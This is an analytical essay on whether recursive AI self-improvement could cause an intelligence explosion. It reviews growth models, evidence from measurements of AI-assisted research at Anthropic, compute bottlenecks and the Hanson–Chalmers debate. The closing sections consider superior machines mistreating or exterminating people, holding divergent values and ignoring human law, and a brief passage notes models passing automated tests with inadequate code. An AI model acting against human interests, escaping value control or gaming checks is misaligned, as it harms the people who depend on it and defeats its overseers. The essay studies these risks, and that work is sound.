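Recent models of the loop usually lead to one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is ability, or technology in the older models, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the initial pace. The returns parameter *r* determines how strongly present ability affects further improvement. If *r* is 0, improvement continues at the same speed and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the speed, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's formula is this equation with *r* at about 2, as Willms's version shows.

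Suppose that ability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.693 a year, the value at which exponential growth doubles every year. Ability then reaches these levels:

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7 | about 1,100 |
| 10 years | 20 | about 1,000 | infinite since about year 2.9 |

After one year, the three levels are so close that a rough test of ability might not distinguish them. Less than two years after that, the third has risen as far as the second does in ten years.

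Nothing in this equation is specific to AI. To see where AI comes in, we need to look at who does the research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that several recent models of self-improvement start from:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find, which Bloom and his colleagues found had happened in chip research. If the number of researchers stays the same, *r* is 1 − *β*, so growth is slower than exponential whenever *β* is above zero. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because the population did too, supplying more and more researchers.

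Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* stand for how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by that efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means that the extra AI researchers help more than the increasing difficulty hinders. (Some estimates use the ratio *λ*/*β* instead. It is a different number, but it is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

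If *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 1, for example, a fixed human staff gives an *r* of 0.5, and AI researchers give an *r* of 1.5. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the human staff take ten years to improve the AI twentyfold, while the AI researchers, starting at the same pace, take about two years and three months. If *λ* is 0.4 instead, AI researchers give an *r* of 0.9. Ability then rises about 190-fold in ten years, which is much faster than with the human staff but slower than exponential growth.

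Most of this is ordinary growth theory. Kremer used an early version of Jones's equation in 1993. Feedback between technologies isn't new either, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. The part due to AI is replacing *L* with *CA*. In Jones's equation, an advance in computing changes human researchers' productivity but not their number. In the new version, every gain in efficiency also enlarges the research staff. Solomonoff had used the same idea in 1985, so it was new to growth theory but not to readers of the early literature on AI.

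We can try the formula with numbers from Kremer's paper. He calculated that a *λ* of 1.2 and a *β* of 0.6 would fit both the long acceleration of population and modern technological progress of about 2% a year. Those values give an *r* of 1.6. They describe whole economies over very long periods, so this isn't a forecast for AI. A *λ* above 1 also means that researchers become more inventive as their number grows, which Ord's version of the equation rules out. Still, an economist in 1993 could have predicted hyperbolic growth from published figures just by replacing people with machines in the model.

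A loop can also run through several industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to a network of research fields, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. A second feedback loop runs through the economy, since higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

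Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This condition is important because sceptics such as Thorstad mainly doubt that the slow parts of the process would speed up in time.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgements, not measurements. If they are about right, chip production is the loop most likely to keep accelerating. It is also close to the loop Hanson prefers and takes the longest to complete a cycle.

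### Logarithmic returns

All these models assume that the speed of improvement depends on a power of ability, but it might depend on something that grows much more slowly. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, took his example from chess, where exponential gains in computing power had raised the ratings of programs in almost a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. He assumed that the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

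d*A*/d*t* = *k* log *A*

With these returns, a rise in intelligence from 1,000 to 1 million only doubles the speed of improvement, rather than multiplying it by a thousand as it would with *r* = 1. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows like *T* log *T*, which Felten describes as "barely more than linear".

Unlike the teachers in the parody of Good's argument, these machines can always improve further, but there is still no explosion. Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, and he thinks people who predict an explosion have to show why it doesn't have them.

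Over short periods, however, logarithmic returns still allow substantial growth. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so Felten's equation needs a small change before ability can start growing from 1. If the speed of improvement is *k*(1 + ln *A*), with the same *k* as before, ability reaches about 22 in ten years, slightly more than with *r* = 0.5. But after a century, ability is about 400 with logarithmic returns and about 1,270 with *r* = 0.5.

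Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the chess example also has the problem that weakened Thorstad's evidence. If *A* in Felten's equation is a rating, it grows almost linearly, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow roughly like *T* to the power of *T*, which is faster than any exponential. Whether the same series of machines improves explosively therefore depends on the scale.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

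Changing the scale of measurement can turn linear growth into exponential growth, but it can't so easily turn a curve that stays finite into one that reaches infinity. Ord points out that if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he therefore separates growth that is faster than any exponential from growth that reaches infinity by some date, which the standard equation combines.

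In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens only because the equation uses powers of *A*. If the speed of improvement is *A* log *A* instead, ability starting at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil had already suggested this form in 2003, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

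Growth like this is rare among smooth curves. But AI improves in rounds, because developers must build each system before they can use it to build the next. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so the doubling time can keep falling forever without ability ever becoming infinite. Suppose each round takes six months, and AI multiplies ability by 2 in the first round, by 4 in the second, by 16 in the third and by 256 in the fourth. After two years, ability has risen about 33,000-fold, and its doubling time has fallen from six months to about three weeks.

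For ability to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If the first round takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 1.5 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Even if each round added only one point to ability, ability would pass every limit by the end of that year.

For ability to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds also have to shrink fast enough. Suppose the first round takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1.5, so that each takes 6 months divided by its number. A hundred rounds then take about 31 months and a thousand take about 45. The total keeps growing without limit, so ability never becomes infinite. Ability also stays finite if the gains shrink as quickly as the ones in McDermott's objection, however short the rounds are.

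Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could make the rounds of self-improvement arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and improving a model's main training process takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but this is only a small part of AI development. The improvements would probably soon run out if the model stayed the same.

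In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a similar limit with a different model. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later development cycles, much like the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor example. More chips or researchers can speed this up, but the length of a cycle limits how much. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gains take at least about ten months to double.

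In Burtsev's basic model, adding chips and researchers speeds up progress without changing the ratio. AI could therefore improve quickly without amplifying its own progress, or begin to amplify it while the pace still looked normal. We couldn't tell which was happening by extending a trend in AI performance.

In the model, laboratories can also cause an explosion together that none could cause alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.8, so the gains within each die out. If each also passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other, their combined ratio is 1.1, and improvements grow as they circulate between the two. This explosion would depend on leaks between competitors, which Hanson thought would hold back a single winner.

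In Ord's own picture of a plausible explosion, ability at first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and later levels off.

In this picture, growth is steady, then goes through a transition, then is steady again at a much faster rate. The same pattern occurs between Hanson's eras, so the shape of the curve doesn't distinguish the loop from past trends. Someone who saw only the curve couldn't tell whether AI was improving itself or factories were producing machine workers.

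Measurements made during the transition could also mislead people. Suppose that ability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, ability is finite at every date, but the standard equation implies that growth that keeps speeding up like this will make ability infinite at some date. Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, such as the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite as soon as the machine stops making them.

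### More researchers or better ones

In these models, *A* usually means the amount of research labour per unit of computing power, not intelligence. Raising *A* a thousandfold gives a laboratory a thousand times as much labour from the same chips, but the labour is no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says researchers still have to model an actual intelligence explosion.

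He regards the labour models as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that were faster. That seems reasonable, so the models may underestimate growth. But it gives us no reason to think machines could become as far above us as we are above mice, because the models don't represent that gap.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for treating numbers as a substitute for talent. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first two GPT papers. The paper's alternative separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. This is more realistic, but a share can't exceed 100%, so once AI can do every task,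 the model can represent further progress only as more research from the same amount of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves research taste and vision for future work, and these are probably much of what the students lack.

The mathematics is strongest for the part of the argument that is least new. Hanson already expected huge numbers of cheap human-level minds to make the economy double within months, and the labour models describe a similar effect within AI research. But Good and Chalmers claimed that better minds would be better at improving minds further. Hanson's trends don't include that claim, and the labour models don't yet test it.

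Chalmers's chain doesn't imply faster-than-exponential growth either, because it guarantees only a minimum percentage gain in each generation. To predict such growth, a defender has to show that the percentage gains would get larger or the generations shorter.

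## What evidence from AI research shows about the loop

When Hanson and Chalmers argued in 2012, no AI system did enough AI research to measure. By 2026 leading companies had such systems, and people could check whether AI's help was making AI improve faster than past trends predicted. It probably was at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Whether the extra speed can sustain itself is much less certain.

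### How much of the research AI does

AI companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several figures that would let the public follow what happens inside these companies, including the share of AI research and development that AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

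To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Because both steps relied on Claude, an outsider would want some of the grades checked by hand.

Even if we knew AI's share of the work accurately, we wouldn't know how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's research is plausibly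 close to full automation by the end of 2027. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a figure that was below 1% as recently as February.

Counting code has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, according to the news site The Decoder. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that Claude's code had been somewhat worse than people's in late 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated that if the code were as good as before, a researcher's total output would be about 2.8 times as high (the square root of eight). This assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work applies.

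Surveying the researchers doesn't settle it either. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, had made them four times as productive. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in another of Anthropic's staff surveys, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

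*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that AI made engineers less productive in a controlled experiment in 2025. METR (2026) had trouble with a newer experiment because developers who had got used to AI avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate the benefit.

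### Progress that beat the trend without a loop

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, regardless of how the work gets done. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI ability, then compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

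Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed that technique, so AI progress can speed up without AI improving itself.

Mythos Preview is an even clearer example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is named for the size of the model's jump in ability. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and said it was confident that the gains it had identified came from human research done without much help from the AI models of the time. It admitted that it could not publish the details that would prove this. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released later, was back near the old trend line.

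These cases also bear on the trend objection, because someone extending a trend would have missed both accelerations. But people caused both, so a defender of the loop can't count every surprise as evidence for it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

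METR's main estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The result depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores:

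| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how fast it was improving, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

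The acceleration could also be a single jump near the end of the data. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue this from the public models alone, with a jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but not after adding the unreleased models that METR included. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. So there was probably a lasting change in pace, but part of the apparent doubling may be a one-off gain.

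Even the low estimates are above the trend. Someone extending the trend from before October 2025 would have predicted no acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Hanson's trend doesn't help, because we can't predict how fast one company's models will improve in 2026 from how often the world economy has doubled.

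However, research that has sped up won't necessarily keep accelerating. If Anthropic's scores climb along a straight line and then along a steeper one, something has sped up the research, but the graph doesn't show whether the line will be steeper again next year. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep making it steeper. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts that we know how well it applies to messier work.

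### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration.

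Readers can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. METR also says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not resolve the disagreement.

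The most specific challenge to the 80% figure is *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). Researchers use computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models. If AI helps them think of and program more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

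The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its research computing to match, software progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have increased it by only 46%. An incentive to buy chips doesn't prove that Anthropic could get enough of them, but Tadepalli is right that ruling out training compute isn't enough. The distinction matters for the loop because a company has to pay for extra chips in every round, whereas better software can multiply the labour it gets from the chips it already has.

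Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's result means that AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the withheld material. The estimate has three steps:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, since companies also train on more chips. If each source used to contribute half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
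2. Labour is only one input to better software, since researchers also need chips for experiments. If the two inputs are equally important and the chips don't increase any faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase in labour has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which agrees surprisingly well with this, though METR distrusts such self-reports. Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

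A sceptic could accept every step of Cotra's argument and still be unimpressed, because ten times the labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Her third step is also a problem for the loop, since AI has to keep increasing the labour supply just to maintain that pace. Cotra replies that AI's contribution is growing quickly, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

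Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He divides the loop into three stages: more capable models provide more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort leads to more capable models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the second, where a shortage of computing power could still hold back the loop. He also points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation, perhaps that research is more productive than they thought, which would also make an explosion more likely. Even so, he thinks it "could still go either way".

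### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A loop can speed up research considerably without sustaining the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates, on a very rough calibration, that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic would meet this condition if, for example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

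Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over about 16 points is only 9% per point. That is too low to pass the test, and the paper considers even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. To reach 15% per point over the same stretch, researchers would have had to become about ten times as productive.

Cotra's estimate is the same, but that doesn't show that the loop has passed the test. Her figure is for the autumn, when the models had gained more points on the index, so the tenfold increase is spread over more points. The paper does predict that the gain per point will rise, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

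The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He thinks OpenAI's data also show a weak loop. On the 15% condition, a loop that weak would mean researchers had become only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. METR's calculation from the volume of code gave at least 2 times, and the staff said 4 times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI helps researchers, which nobody has measured well.

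Naam published his essay in late September, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report five weeks later weakened his case that progress was not speeding up, at least at Anthropic, but a doubled pace is not a runaway one. His point that companies may need better AI just to maintain the pace has held up well. As ideas get harder to find and hiring slows, AI could be doing a great deal of research while the trend line stays straight.

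### When computing power runs short

Estimates of the returns parameter *r* leave the same question open. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini's range included values above and below 1, and Whitfill and Wu describe earlier research by Ege Erdil and colleagues as finding, on imperfect and mixed evidence, that *r* may be above 1. But even an *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion only if AI researchers can make progress without a matching increase in computing power.

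Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether a shortage of compute could prevent an intelligence explosion. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can make up for the shortage with more or better thinking, for instance by designing smaller experiments. If *σ* is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping because there aren't enough chips to test the ideas.

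Suppose that labour and computing have equal weight and the supply of chips is fixed. If *σ* is low, say 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies research effort by about 1.8, and infinitely much labour only doubles it. If *σ* is 1, ten times as much labour multiplies effort by about 3.2, and there is no ceiling. A twofold speed-up therefore doesn't show whether a laboratory is close to a limit.

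If *σ* is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One paper estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using a lot more computing per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute and *σ* is high. This method gives a *σ* of 2.58, so an explosion driven by software alone looks possible.

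But the models also grew enormously, and an experiment that was informative about a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a huge one in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated *σ* using the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

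The two versions disagree because they measure the price of research differently. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, and a company buys far more computing per employee. If we count raw computing, the company has switched to the input that got cheaper. If we count large experiments, each one now costs ten times as much, and the company has paid for them anyway, presumably because its researchers couldn't do without them.

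Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers had a figure for research computing only from OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training that year, so the researchers assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong. That estimate's very close fit to the data isn't impressive, because the same figures for training compute appear on both sides of its equation.

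The version based on raw computing has a different problem. If raw computing were the right thing to count, accounting for model size should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely.

Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing grows faster too. This inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's research computing also grew. Davidson also mentions that some improvements may work only in very large models, in which case even brilliant researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not discover them.

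### Mathematics as a precedent

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks these objections underestimate how well AI research suits AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He gives the example of GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. The subjects where AI has reached or passed the human level are ones with many results that a computer can check, and he argues that AI research is one of these, like mathematics. If AI became as good at AI research as it is at mathematics, he thinks a single year could bring as much progress as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

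Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a good measure and making sure models can't cheat on it. Patel replied that researchers already have a good measure in how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. They could also test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He adds that people who know only machine learning can do much of the necessary work. In a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, he compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better model designs did. The data improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. An AI system that was good at machine learning could take over that work without being an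 expert in anything else.

Mathematics is a real precedent for AI going suddenly from weak to superhuman in a subject, and sceptics who point to AI's present failures in AI research should take that seriously. But checking an idea about training may mean training a model, which takes much more compute than checking a proof. If the best ideas need large experiments to confirm them, Patel's comparison with mathematics is weaker, because AI research would face the limit that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

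Automatic checks can also be misleading. According to METR's *Notes*, about half of the code changes by AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic also covers well-specified tasks, where models have the advantage Patel describes, so it doesn't show whether they are getting equally good at deciding what to research.

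### What researchers expect

Researchers disagreed about the argument long before any of this evidence existed. In 2016, when AI could do almost no research, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers about one version of it. In this version, AI does nearly all research and, within five years, the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. Of those who answered, 12% thought it quite likely that the argument was broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half gave it at least a roughly even chance.

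*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected models to become very good at coding first and at AI research soon afterwards. Nearly all were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural consequence, but they disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would be. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

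The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. They found some participants through papers on self-improvement and others through recommendations and contacts in an AI safety programme, so people who already took the idea seriously were more likely to be included. The gap between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret, because company researchers see unreleased models but also chose to work at places trying to build such systems.

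Two forecasters who understand a question differently could give the same probability while expecting quite different things. For a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR carefully defined a tripling in the pace of AI progress, using the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants still understood the question differently.

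### A measurement that would tell them apart

To tell a self-amplifying loop from ordinary fast progress, Burtsev proposes measuring both parts of his ratio: how much a more capable model increases the productivity of later research, and how much harder research becomes as models improve. Researchers would have to measure both over several generations of models and track how much of the gain carries through review, testing and training into the next generation.

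Suppose that each extra point of capability makes researchers 12% more productive and makes the next point 10% harder to achieve. If the whole productivity gain reaches the next model, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 1.2, and improvements grow from one generation to the next. If a quarter of the gain is lost, for example because people can't review the AI's work fast enough, the ratio falls to 0.9 and improvements shrink toward zero. Test scores could look equally impressive in both cases for a while.

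A company could measure the gain from its newest model by randomly assigning similar research teams, with equal computing power, to that model or the previous one. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept an older model for a few weeks. To estimate how hard further improvements are, the company would also need to record the labour and computing each one took. Anthropic's published figures on Claude's share of the work can't replace these measurements, because Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research without improving each new model's research ability enough to keep the acceleration going.

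## Is conflict with more capable machines a familiar kind of conflict?

Suppose the loop does keep going, and people soon share the world with machines far more capable than themselves. Chalmers had two main worries about this in 2010. The machines might treat us badly, because systems that evolved to reproduce themselves have little reason to defer to anyone. They might also have different values, so even a peaceful future would lack much of what we care about. Hanson replied in 2012 that older generations have always had both worries about younger ones.

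### Retirement and bequests

Hanson starts by noting that children are at the mercy of adults, and that old people lose bargaining power as their abilities decline and more capable generations grow up. In the extreme, he says, a new generation might exterminate the old one. Natural selection made people care about elderly relatives, though people have still killed the old in severe shortages. Modern economies have a better arrangement, in which people save while they are strong and strangers pay them once they are weak. Fraud, taxes and inflation reduce the payments, but people in rich countries usually get them.

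The conflict over values is just as old. Our ancestors of a few centuries ago would probably dislike many of our loyalties and customs. Parents try to pass on their values by teaching them, but the effect fades. Hanson suggests that people could leave money to descendants on condition that they keep up certain loyalties. Compound interest would make the sums large, since $1,000 at 5% grows to about $131,500 in a century. The law now enforces few such conditions because people dislike letting the dead control the living.

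Hanson therefore proposes to deal with superintelligence by strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. He expects later generations to hesitate before breaking promises to us, because doing so would endanger the contracts they rely on among themselves. Chalmers's ideal was AI systems that provably would always have benign values and would build only systems that had them too. Hanson admits that contracts might not work in every scenario, but thinks they are far easier and safer than Chalmers's approach. They are at least easier, since contract law already exists and nobody has the proof Chalmers wanted.

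### Replacing "AI" with "descendants"

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"* reprints a comment in which Hanson made the same point more vividly. He was responding to a chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which warned that machines would surpass us in manufacturing, science and even charm. The chapter said we could not negotiate with them, because they could produce anything we offered more effectively themselves, and that they might destroy us incidentally. Hanson replaced "machines" and "AI" in this passage with "descendants". It still made sense, so he concluded that it hardly matters whether our successors are machines or meat, or whether they get their power from intelligence or brute strength.

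He thinks the real cause of the conflict is acceleration. Human capacities have grown faster and faster, and whenever their growth sped up, values changed faster too. If people live as long as before while everything else speeds up, their lives will overlap with those of stronger and stranger descendants.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until designers knew how to give AI stable and desirable goals. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism" because he thinks it would sacrifice economic growth to control what our descendants want, much as political totalitarians sacrifice growth to keep political control. He is wary of the power needed to stop every team in the world from building AI with unapproved values. But he accepts that the approach deserves consideration, and that it probably works only for AI, if it works at all. So even on his account, an older generation might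 be able to control the values of its machine descendants in a way that parents never could with their children.

The person who reposted Hanson's comment replied that we could also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our descendant, but we wouldn't treat it like a child. Someone has to show that AI resembles our descendants in the ways that matter. This seems right. "A hungry tiger might eat you" remains true if we replace "tiger" with "animal", but that doesn't make hamsters dangerous. Similarly, Hanson's substitution shows that the danger is conceivable with any descendants, but not that it is equally likely with all of them. Another participant in the discussion noted that human generations have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

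The reply also rejects the charge of brainwashing, since anyone who builds an AI system influences its values. Picking an unfriendly design because it is easier is as much a choice as picking a friendly one. This is a good defence of designing an AI system carefully, but it doesn't answer Hanson's fear of whoever would have to stop everyone else.

### Payment and law

Chalmers raised two problems for Hanson's contracts, both of which come from the enormous difference in power. People may not be able to offer the machines as much as the machines could gain in other ways. The machines may also have little incentive to respect human law. Even human invaders, whose motives were much like those of the indigenous people they met, often had little regard for local law. Chalmers concluded that contracts could help only if the machines' values were already in a suitable range, so we would still have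 to solve the problem of giving machines good values.

The problem of payment is less serious than it looks. Retired people don't have to sell their labour, because they own houses, shares and pension rights that other people pay for. Someone who owned land or power stations could live well beside machines that were better at everything, as long as the machines respected that ownership. So whether people can pay depends mostly on whether the machines respect the law.

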